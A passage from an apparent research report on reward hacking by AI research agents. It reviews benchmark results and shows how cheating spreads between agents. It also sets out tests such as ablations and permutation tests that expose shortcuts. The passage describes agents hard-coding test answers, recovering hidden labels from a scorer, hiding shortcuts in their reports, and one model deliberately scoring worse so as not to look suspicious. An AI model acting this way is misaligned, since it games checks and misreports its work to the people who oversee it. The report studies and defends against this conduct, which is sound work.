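The no-signal task is the clearest case because every score above 50% comes from luck or from information about the public labels. With 100 rows, the public test set has 20 labels. A program that guesses gets 10 right on average and 15 or more right about one time in 50. An agent that tries 100 unrelated guessing programs has an 88% chance of finding at least one that gets 15 or more right.

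The best of k such programs on n labels is expected to score about 0.5 + z × 0.5/√n, where z is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. z is 1.16 for five programs and 2.51 for 100.

| Labels in the public test | Best of 5 programs | Best of 100 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| 20,000 | 50.4% | 50.9% |

The formula is slightly too high for the smallest test, where the exact figure for the best of 100 is 77.3%. Real models trained on the same data also tend to make similar guesses, so 100 of them amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. But an agent that changes one prediction at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls can work out all 20 labels in about 20 submissions.

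Whichever program scores highest, its expected accuracy on new data is still 50%. For the best of 100 programs, that would be a drop of about 27 points, close to the median drop of 25 points in the runs that the judges called hacks.

The honest report would be that the features don't predict the labels, that the scores vary about as much as they would by chance, and that accuracy on new data should be around 50%. An agent could reach this conclusion by comparing its best score with the best of an equal number of random guesses, but the instructions didn't encourage this. The agent was supposed to keep experimenting until someone interrupted it, and the template for its final summary covered the best score, why that solution "worked best", and, last, dead ends.

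Agents make the same mistake when they are asked a question instead of given a score to raise. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) gave agents datasets in which there was nothing to find, and some still confidently answered yes. One reported that having children is associated with fewer extramarital affairs. In the vast majority of these cases, the agent had misunderstood statistical significance or tried several models and relied on the one with the most significant result.

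Agents also pick the luckiest result in more realistic research. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the InnovationEval case study, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researcher removed the gains from this selection.

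In a ResearchGym task on splitting scientific text into units for a language model, Li and colleagues found that the grader itself takes the highest of several scores, including one for each random seed, and compares it with a single score from an existing method. An ordinary method therefore has several chances to score well by luck.

Agents may also mistake noise for progress. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. In a task about training a small language model faster, only 16% of the results that agents judged to be improvements beat the run's previous best, compared with 29% in a chip-design task. Later experiments built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the first task and 52% in the second, so a lucky score early in a run can influence much of the work that follows.

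### How much weight the 57.1% can bear

The *BAITBENCH* rate is high partly because the researchers looked for tasks that would produce cheating. They first ran the original autoresearch project with five agents and saw no cheating, even when they told the agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results or set targets the agents couldn't reach. The researchers suspect that an agent with endless legitimate settings to adjust has less reason to cheat. They then designed smaller tasks in which a shortcut offered a large and immediate gain.

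The planted shortcuts are realistic, since real datasets also contain repeated users and near-copies. But real datasets contain many other patterns too, and the most useful one is seldom a shortcut that fails completely on new data. The benchmark shows that agents will often take such a shortcut when it is there, but not how often they will come across one in real data.

Whether the entity-overlap shortcut is a hack depends on how people will use the model. A shop that wants to predict its existing customers' spending should look at what each of them spent before. Looking up past spending fails only if the model has to work for new customers, and the basic prompt didn't include that requirement. Its instruction was to get the lowest error, which agents could do using only the training data. The prompt with the added rule named entity overlap as a shortcut to avoid, so hacks under that prompt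 are better evidence that agents disregard what their users want.

The judges' definition of reward hacking is also broad. It includes "ordinary optimization" that leads to a high public score and a poor held-out one, even if the program contains nothing suspicious. Suppose an agent tries five standard models on the no-signal task with 20 public labels and submits the best. Its expected score would be about 63% on the public labels and about 50% on the held-out ones. A judge could call that a hack, although most people would consider it a beginner's mistake.

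The definition is too narrow in another respect. The public test file contained the correct labels, which agents were allowed to use only through the evaluator. In the no-signal task, agents often read the labels directly and used them to compare models. The judges were not supposed to count this unless it affected the submitted program or its held-out score, so the 16.3% rate leaves out some agents that broke the rules but gained nothing.

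The judges disagreed most on this task. GPT-5.4 called 21.0% of the no-signal runs hacks, and Claude Opus 4.6 called 11.7%. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.52, compared with 0.89 for entity overlap and 0.94 for near-duplicates. In all 41 no-signal runs that both judges called hacks, the evidence was in the run's history and not directly visible in the final code.

The overall rate doesn't depend on these difficult cases. Without the no-signal task, it rises to 77.5%. A third judge, GLM-5.2, from a different developer than any of the agents, labelled 59.5% of all runs as hacks. The judges' accuracy is less certain. Human reviewers checked 25 runs, most of them difficult, and each of the two original judges agreed with them on 19.

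### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents in these tests worked alone, but Wen and colleagues' nine agents could read one another's findings and reuse one another's code, so one agent's exploit could spread to the others.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to suit particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. For example, if a program should double its input but a test requires 3 to become 7, an honest agent would submit the correct program or report the faulty test. A cheating agent would add a line that returns 7 when the input is 3.

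When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked every program that passed the tests as "accepted". Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared there, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
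|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna because some agents cheated without seeing an example. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

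Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it, and the experiments support both explanations. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. So permission matters, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been penalised. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway.

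Trivial strategies should be especially easy to pass on, because a single sentence such as "choose the most common answer" describes the whole method. A high score beside that sentence on a leaderboard would work much like the "accepted" label. No experiment has tested this directly. Agents may be less inclined to copy on research tasks than on Vaid's problems, because an honest research method usually earns at least a modest score, whereas no honest program could pass every test in Vaid's problems.

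Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code had an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

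Cheating didn't reliably carry over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a second problem 70% of the time if it came up in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. These results suggest that most of the influence comes from what an agent can currently see, so clearing the shared record between tasks might reduce cheating.

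Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but their effect depended on whether the cheat had already been accepted. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, and 82% cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted. On a leaderboard that posts scores automatically, a trivial strategy would usually receive its high score before another agent had time to object.

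## When a trivial solution counts as reward hacking

If a research agent scores 0.88 by counting answers, its developers may decide that it chases scores and shouldn't do safety research unsupervised. That decision depends on four claims:

1. The agent submitted a trivial strategy.
2. It could tell that people wanted something else.
3. It submitted the strategy because of the score.
4. It therefore tends to put scores above what people intend.

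In the sense used so far, reward hacking requires only a high score and an unmet goal. A lie detector that always answers "honest" is a hack even if the agent never noticed the problem. People who say that an agent "cheated" are usually also making a claim about what it knew and why it acted, and often about how it will behave on other tasks.

A trivial solution can have an innocent explanation. The instructions may have been unclear, ordinary optimisation may have ended on a bad proxy, or the simple strategy may be a real discovery.

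### When the simple method is the discovery

Simple methods sometimes beat elaborate ones fairly. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as films and products, all from papers at leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, could often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset of product reviews, even a constant answer, recommending the same popular items to everyone, did better than a neural method.

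Later studies of recommenders mostly had similar results. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) found that properly tuned matrix factorization beat its well-known neural replacement. In a 2021 follow-up to the original study, simple methods beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

Time-series forecasting turned out differently. In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested several forecasting models built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Single-layer linear models beat them on nine datasets, and on exchange rates, even repeating the last known value did better. Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) responded with *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*. Their transformer reads a series in short segments instead of one time step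 at a time, and generally beat the linear models, especially on large datasets. The simple baselines had exposed a weakness in the earlier designs that a better design could fix. Nie and colleagues left exchange rates out of their main tests, partly because repeating the last value works so well there.

An agent that submitted the last-value rule for exchange rates might be serving its user well, because the rule gives accurate forecasts with very little computation. One test is whether the person who set the task would still want the result after learning how the agent got it. Someone who needs a forecast probably would, but a lie detector that always answers "honest" would be useless to the person who asked for it.

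Choosing the most common answer is a harder case, because it is a respected way to answer mathematics questions. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had a model solve each problem several times and took its most common answer, which raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models by treating the most common answer as correct. Either method would satisfy someone who only wants correct answers.

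Wen and colleagues were studying supervision, however, and the rule bypassed both the weak teacher and the strong model. PGR is supposed to measure how much a strong model gains from a weak teacher, and the rule's score is no evidence of such a gain. Still, the rule needs no correct labels and also works on harder problems, and agreement between attempts is a reasonable source of supervision. A paper making that case for mathematics with short answers might be worth publishing. Whether the submission is a hack or a finding therefore depends on what the agent claims to have shown.

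### Unclear instructions

An agent that misunderstood its task needs better instructions, and its mistake is weak evidence about its motives. Some early experiments in *BAITBENCH* support misunderstanding as an explanation for cheating. They used PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a small language model to do well on a test. The standard prompt includes several explicit rules, one of which forbids training on the test data. The researchers recorded no cheating in four runs with these rules. When they removed four of the rules, agents cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test data. The researchers suspect that the agents took the shorter prompt as permission to do anything that raised the score. The runs used different models and time limits, so the evidence is only suggestive.

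A clear rule against relying on shortcuts should stop reward hacking that comes from misunderstanding the instructions. On *BAITBENCH*, such a rule reduced GPT-5.4's rate of reward hacking from 62.2% to 37.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.9% to 65.0%, while the other five models showed no clear change. Misunderstanding may therefore account for a good part of GPT-5.4's reward hacking, but much less of the other models'.

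In a smaller experiment, the researchers also made agents reflect by labelling every attempt "valid", "invalid" or "unsure" and giving a reason. Agents could not keep an attempt they had labelled invalid. Among runs that logged at least one attempt, the rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without them.

An older result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, supports the same conclusion. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR gave OpenAI's o3 model a programming task 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response included a plan to hack the task. Rogero reproduces the results.

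| What the added instruction asked for | Responses with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| No instruction added | 80% |
| Keeping to approaches that the task's author probably had in mind | 95% |
| No cheating | 80% |
| No reward hacking | 70% |
| No shortcuts, because the work would help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

With 20 responses per prompt, each figure has a standard error of around five to ten points, so the differences may be noise. But most responses included a hack even after an explicit request not to cheat, which is hard to attribute to unclear wording.

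### What agents know about their own exploits

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, but it planned to find and return the answer that the grader had already computed. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

Asking the model afterwards may prompt a judgement it hadn't made before. METR also had some evidence from the time of the decision, because OpenAI shared a small sample of o3's private reasoning. In the flagged cases, that reasoning contained the same plans that o3 described openly in its output. This shows that the hacks were deliberate, but it is weaker evidence that o3 considered them unwanted at the time.

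Some of METR's cases were hard to classify. In one task, o3 often assumed that the environment contained the correct answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit from hacking in training. In another task, models used programming operations that the instructions prohibited. METR left this task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were breaking the rule on purpose or had forgotten it.

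The largest set of evidence on research agents comes from *BAITBENCH*. Its two judges agreed that 681 runs were reward hacks. The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read what the agents wrote in those runs.

| What the agent wrote | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a success | 42.7% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
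| Mentioned only overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
| Nothing that showed awareness | 6.8% |
| No usable text | 0.9% |

The researchers conclude that "agents frequently submitted exploits they recognized as invalid". The table supports this for about one run in six. An agent can identify a pattern without knowing that a solution based on it is unwanted. If it writes "each device's past average predicts its next value very well", it may think it has built a good model. That would be reasonable under the basic prompt, which asked only for the lowest error.

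The runs with the added rule are more revealing. The rule required agents to discard any result that depended on a shortcut and to report the problem. The researchers compared 238 pairs of runs in which the same agent hacked the same dataset with and without the rule. With the rule, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, while the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. In about a quarter of the runs with the rule, the agent acknowledged a problem with its method and submitted it anyway. This is good evidence that the agent knew people wanted something else, but the acknowledgment is also a form of disclosure.

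A developer who counts admissions of flawed methods against a model could distrust the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the validity of its method in 34.7% of its hacked runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1.1% of its hacked runs and presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of them. Sonnet may have understood the problem more often or been more candid about it, but either way its users were more likely to learn about the shortcut.

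An agent may also be aware of something it never writes down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of the training episodes Anthropic sampled, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. The lack of an admission in an agent's log is therefore only modest evidence that the agent was not reward hacking.

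### Did the agent submit it for the score?

In one sense, every agent in a keep-or-discard loop submits its method because of the score. An agent that followed the loop exactly on *BAITBENCH* could end up with a shortcut without choosing it over an honest method. The judges' broad definition of reward hacking covered such cases.

Judging by the logs, agents seem to have climbed gradually towards the shortcut fairly often. The researchers compared hacked and honest runs by the same model under the same conditions. In a randomly chosen pair, the hacked run had marked more of its experiments "keep" about 76% of the time. A gradual climb would produce this pattern, but so would deliberately refining a shortcut the agent had already found, so the count can't establish which happened in any single run.

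Some actions are much harder to explain as ordinary optimisation. Wen and colleagues describe agents that recovered test labels from the scoring service. An agent found the five test items it was least sure about and submitted both possible labels for each, leaving its other predictions unchanged. The label with the higher score had to be correct. Building a better model doesn't require this, whereas an agent might count answers simply because it was exploring the data.

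Højmark and colleagues cite an even clearer case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels and then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that had misunderstood its task would have no reason to hide its success.

Even a deliberate exploit doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing a high score. METR points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an evaluation. It may have learned in training that certain tricks work, and now use them on tasks that resemble its training tasks.

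### From one exploit to a general tendency

Højmark and colleagues separate reward hacking from **reward-seeking**, which they define as how much a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. For example, a model could learn to skip difficult tests without considering what the grader rewards. A developer could infer little from that narrow habit about how the model behaves when there are no tests to skip. A reward-seeking model would look for whatever the grader rewards in each new task.

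The two are hard to tell apart by watching a model work, because a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents describing a world in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
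3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured how often each used the first style.

If the first copy uses that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the 50-point gap measures how much the model follows the grader's preference over users'. Changing only the grader's preference wouldn't have measured this, because a model might reasonably treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want.

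The researchers also put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. They tested two versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
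|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version would have looked very honest in tests run only under the second belief. A similar gap appeared in a task about falsifying reports.

The most relevant result for inferring a tendency from an exploit comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they routinely edited the test files instead of solving the problems. On a choice between two coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain the increase. Repeatedly rewarding the models for hacking seems to have made them more inclined to favour graders in general, though by very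 different amounts.

This doesn't show that an agent caught with one trivial exploit is reward-seeking. Redwood's models had been through training that rewarded hacking, whereas a research agent may find a shortcut because someone left it in the data. Højmark and colleagues also note that they studied one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and that released models go through safety training that the versions they studied had not.

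In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made a first attempt to repeat the finding elsewhere. The method didn't show the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean the set-up was poor.

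*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which might explain why the tendency appears in some models and not in others. A trick such as editing test files works only where there are test files to edit, while working out what the grader rewards can help in almost any task.

A tendency can also spread without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple simulated policy in which a trait was correlated with good actions but wasn't part of the reward. The trait became more common anyway, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. The paper tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's attempts involve checking what the grader counts, and those attempts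 get an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the rest. If training reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that involve checking the grader rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.6/0.5 = 60%, even if the designers wanted only better code.

In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduced a framework for measuring such pressures during training. It could help developers find out why a tendency became more common, but to judge a particular agent, they still need to look at what that agent did.

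### Three agents that find the same rule

Suppose three agents work on the mathematics testbed, and each finds that choosing the most common answer gives a PGR of 0.88. The best honest method any of them has found scores 0.24.

Agent A submits the honest method. It tells the researchers that the testbed has a shortcut, gives the shortcut's score, and suggests that they fix the data before trusting any high result. In this report's terms, agent A has run a trivial baseline and produced no exploit, even though it wrote the same program as the others.

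Agent B submits the rule and explains in the first line of its report that the method ignores the teacher's labels and that the score isn't evidence of weak-to-strong learning. If its instructions were to raise PGR by any permitted method, agent B has followed them and left the judgement to people. But it has still put a misleading number on the leaderboard, where other agents may copy the method without reading the report. Disclosure also has to be specific. "We aggregate answers across solutions" would be accurate, but most readers wouldn't realise from that alone that the method doesn't use the teacher's labels.

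Agent C submits the rule as "consensus-guided weak-to-strong transfer" and writes that the strong model has learned to correct its teacher's mistakes. This is the most harmful report, because someone might build on it. Agent C may have carelessly believed its own explanation without testing whether the teacher's labels mattered, or it may have written "this bypasses the teacher completely" in its notes and left that out of the report. The submission would be the same in both cases, so a reader would need the logs to tell which happened.

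Wen and colleagues don't report how their agents described the shortcuts or whether the agents recognised them as unwanted. They do report that the agents found and used the rule, which is consistent with both B and C.

### How much an exploit should change an evaluator's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a developer thinks 20% of agents like these tend to put scores above the task's intent. On a task with an easy shortcut, 80% of those agents would submit the shortcut, and so would 50% of the others, through ordinary optimisation or misunderstanding.

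The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Before the exploit, the odds that an agent puts scores first are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of 0.4/1.4, about 29%. The exploit raises the developer's suspicion by only nine percentage points because many other agents would have done the same.

Now suppose the logs show that the agent knew the rule bypassed the teacher, and the agent concealed this in its report. Perhaps 48% of agents that put scores first would submit the shortcut and hide it, compared with 4% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds are 0.25 × 12 = 3, and the probability that the agent puts scores first is 75%.

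The same figures for 1,000 agents are easier to compare.

| What the agent did | Agents that put scores first (200) | Other agents (800) | Share that put scores first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted the shortcut, all cases | 160 | 400 | 29% |
| Submitted it and knowingly hid what it was | 96 | 32 | 75% |
| Submitted it openly, or without recognising it | 64 | 368 | 15% |
| Did not submit it | 40 | 400 | 9% |

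An agent that submits the shortcut openly, like agent B, becomes less suspicious than it was at the start, because most agents that put scores first would have hidden the shortcut. A developer who treated every exploit alike would estimate a 29% chance that agent B puts scores first, instead of 15%.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% of agents put scores first, an exploit that the agent knowingly hid raises the probability that it is one of them to 39% instead of 75%. If the shortcut is so obvious that 70% of the other agents would submit it too, the exploit alone raises the original 20% only to 22%. A shortcut that takes real effort to find, or that the instructions prohibit by name, would be stronger evidence.

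Repeated exploits add less evidence than they seem to. If ten exploits were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios of 1.6 would give about 110 and raise the probability from 20% to 96%. But ten runs of one model on one flawed task mostly show again that the task has an easy shortcut. Exploits on ten unrelated tasks, with clear instructions each time, would come closer to justifying the figure. Behaviour also varies from run to run. In 82 of 552 matched pairs on *BAITBENCH*, the same agent hacked a dataset under one prompt but not the other, so the tendency may be better described as a rate than as a trait that an agent either has or lacks.

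The exploit is much stronger evidence about the evaluation than about the agent. Once a researcher has confirmed that the labels came from counting answers, they know that a strategy using neither the teacher nor the student scores 0.88 on the testbed. This is true whether the program was written by agent A, B or C, or by a person. The exploit remains weak evidence about the agent until someone checks what the agent disclosed and whether it knew what the researchers wanted.

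## Tests that show whether a result depends on the intended method

A PGR of 0.88 can come from a strong model that learned from its weak teacher, or from a program that counted answers. Several tests can distinguish the two. The quickest takes minutes and the slowest involves reading hundreds of logged commands, so it makes sense to run them roughly from quickest to slowest.

### Comparing the score with trivial baselines

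An evaluator can start by running a few trivial strategies through the submission's scorer. A reasonable set includes a constant answer, the untouched model, rules based on a single feature such as length, and a model that sees only part of each item. For the mathematics testbed, the set should also include rules that use information from multiple items, such as choosing the most common answer.

If a trivial baseline scores about as well as the submission, the score is not evidence that the intended method works. The submission might still be doing something different from the baseline, and comparing their predictions is a quick way to check. Suppose the submission and the most-common-answer rule are both 82% accurate. If they made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 0.82² + 0.18², or about 70%, of the items. If they agree on 99%, the submission is very probably using the same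 rule.

The original model has to be set up properly, or the extra training will look more effective than it is. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark. Before the extra training, the model did much worse on questions wrapped in its official chat template than on plain questions. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model up to the score it could already get without the template.

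A partial-input baseline takes a little more work. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The third step matters because a model trained on whole examples may fail on half of one due to the unfamiliar format. Its failure wouldn't show that the remaining half lacks clues.

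Feng and colleagues mainly warn against trusting a baseline that fails. They added a code word to each sentence in the SNLI pairs, using A, C or E for the first sentence and B, D or F for the second. A with B means "entailment", A with F means "contradiction" and A with D means "neutral", and the other six pairs follow a similar scheme. Each code word appears equally often with every label, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code, but a model that sees both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

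They found a milder case in the original data. A model that read only the second sentence was 70.1% accurate. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although a person would learn almost nothing from that noun. For example, the word "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because the training data contained captions of children smiling at cameras. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the first model's errors.

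A partial-input baseline could miss the most-common-answer rule in the same way. Suppose an evaluator hides the mathematics problems and trains a model to judge one solution at a time. The model's input doesn't show how many other solutions end in the same number, so it might do little better than chance. The evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the testbed had no shortcut.

A baseline's success also doesn't show that a particular model uses the same cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether AI judges rely on such a cue when they look for the mistake in an agent's log. The researchers move the cue and leave the mistake where it was. If the judge's answer changes, the cue caused the change.

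### Scrambling an ingredient

For a research method, the equivalent check is an ablation. Scrambling the component under study is often better than removing it. Without its teacher's labels, for example, a method may not run or may train on fewer examples. Scrambling the labels preserves their number and format but removes their information about individual examples.

For weak-to-strong supervision, the test has four steps:

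1. Run the method with the real weak labels and record its PGR.
2. Shuffle the weak labels among the training examples.
3. Run the whole method again with the same settings.
4. Compute the new PGR using the original teacher's accuracy.

In the earlier invented example, the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 85%. If the PGR is still 0.88 after the shuffle, the method didn't use the weak labels, but if it falls to around zero or lower, the method did. The PGR can fall below zero because a student that only guesses gets −0.40.

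A method that still performs well after the shuffle may be drawing on the strong model's own knowledge rather than using an exploit. Replacing the strong model with a copy of the weak one is a second test that helps distinguish these cases. The table shows how hypothetical methods might perform on both tests.

| Method | PGR in a normal run | PGR with weak labels shuffled | PGR with strong model replaced |
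|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most common answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prompt the strong model without training it | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Train the strong model on the weak labels | 0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Let the strong model correct the weak labels, then train on them | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 |

The shuffle is the right test of how much the teacher's labels contribute, and prompting the strong model fails it. If the goal is to draw out what the strong model knows by any means, the last column matters more, and prompting does fine there. Counting answers is the only method that neither change affects.

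A test that shuffles the weak labels may need more than one run. Wen and colleagues describe a method with a PGR of 0.93 on the chat data that looks inside the strong model for a direction separating better responses from worse ones. The search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels. Suppose a simplified version has an accuracy of 82% and a PGR of 0.88 when it chooses correctly. With shuffled labels, the choice is a coin flip, and the wrong end gives an accuracy of 18% and a PGR of −1.68. About half of the shuffled runs would still score 0.88, so an evaluator who tried only one could easily conclude that the labels didn't matter.

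Shuffling can also make an exploit look legitimate. In the coding example, a rule that accepted everything by model A could use the weak labels to identify model A as the better one. A full shuffle would remove that information, so the rule's score would usually fall, as a legitimate method's would. An evaluator who suspects this can shuffle the labels only among programs by the same model. Model A would still have more teacher-approved programs than model B, so the rule would keep its PGR of 0.6. That would show that it used the labels only to compare the two models.

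Agents also run ablations themselves, usually to find parts of a method they can remove. Wen and colleagues report that their agents tested the parts of each method extensively and had usually removed most of those that contributed nothing. This simplifies a method but doesn't protect against exploits. An agent that keeps whatever raises the score will keep a shortcut, because removing it would lower the score the most.

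Scrambling has changed how researchers see a well-known result from a common way of training models on mathematics, in which a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that replaced these rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. About three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on the rewards containing information about correctness. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

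The 21.4-point gain can still be a real improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that training with random rewards can make an ability the model already has easier to use, because the prompt still elicits useful behaviour and some of the random updates reinforce it. In one of its experiments, the researchers trained a model on strings of random tokens, and the outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction. But on this benchmark, a researcher could attribute at most 7.7 points, the difference between the two gains, to learning from correct rewards.

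### Permutation tests and control tasks

A permutation test shuffles the data many times to estimate what scores chance alone would produce. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes two kinds. The first shuffles the true labels. An evaluator trains and tests the classifier on, say, 999 shuffled versions of the data and counts how many score at least as high as the original. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 1,000, so it is 0.001 if no shuffled version scores as high.

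This test exposes the always-honest classifier, which scores 90% on every shuffled version and so has a p-value of 1. But the length rule passes. It was 80% accurate on the original 1,000 answers, and shuffling the labels would lower that to about 69%, give or take one point. A low p-value shows that a classifier has found a real pattern in the data, and in this dataset the length of an answer does predict its label.

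The second kind shuffles each feature separately among items with the same label. This preserves how well each feature predicts the label by itself but destroys the relationships between features. Ojala and Garriga use it to test whether a classifier exploits those relationships. An evaluator could apply the same idea to sentence pairs by shuffling the first sentences among all the pairs labelled "contradiction", and doing the same for the other two labels. A classifier that compares the sentences should then do much worse, because the sentences in most pairs would be unrelated, while one that looks only at the second sentence would score the same.

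A permutation test can give a misleading result for a research agent if it leaves out the agent's search. On the no-signal task from *BAITBENCH*, getting 15 of the 20 public labels right looks significant for a single guessing program, but the best of 100 such programs usually does at least that well. A fair test would have to let the agent search again on every shuffled version of the data.

Doing enough shuffled runs is seldom affordable. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19, and repeating Wen and colleagues' main run 19 times would cost about $340,000. Testing the finished method on data the agent has never been scored on is a much cheaper way to remove the benefit of the search.

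A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity, for example to detect whether the model is lying. A probe may score well because the information was already accessible in that activity, or because the probe is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Control tasks help researchers distinguish between these two explanations.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identify parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

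| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
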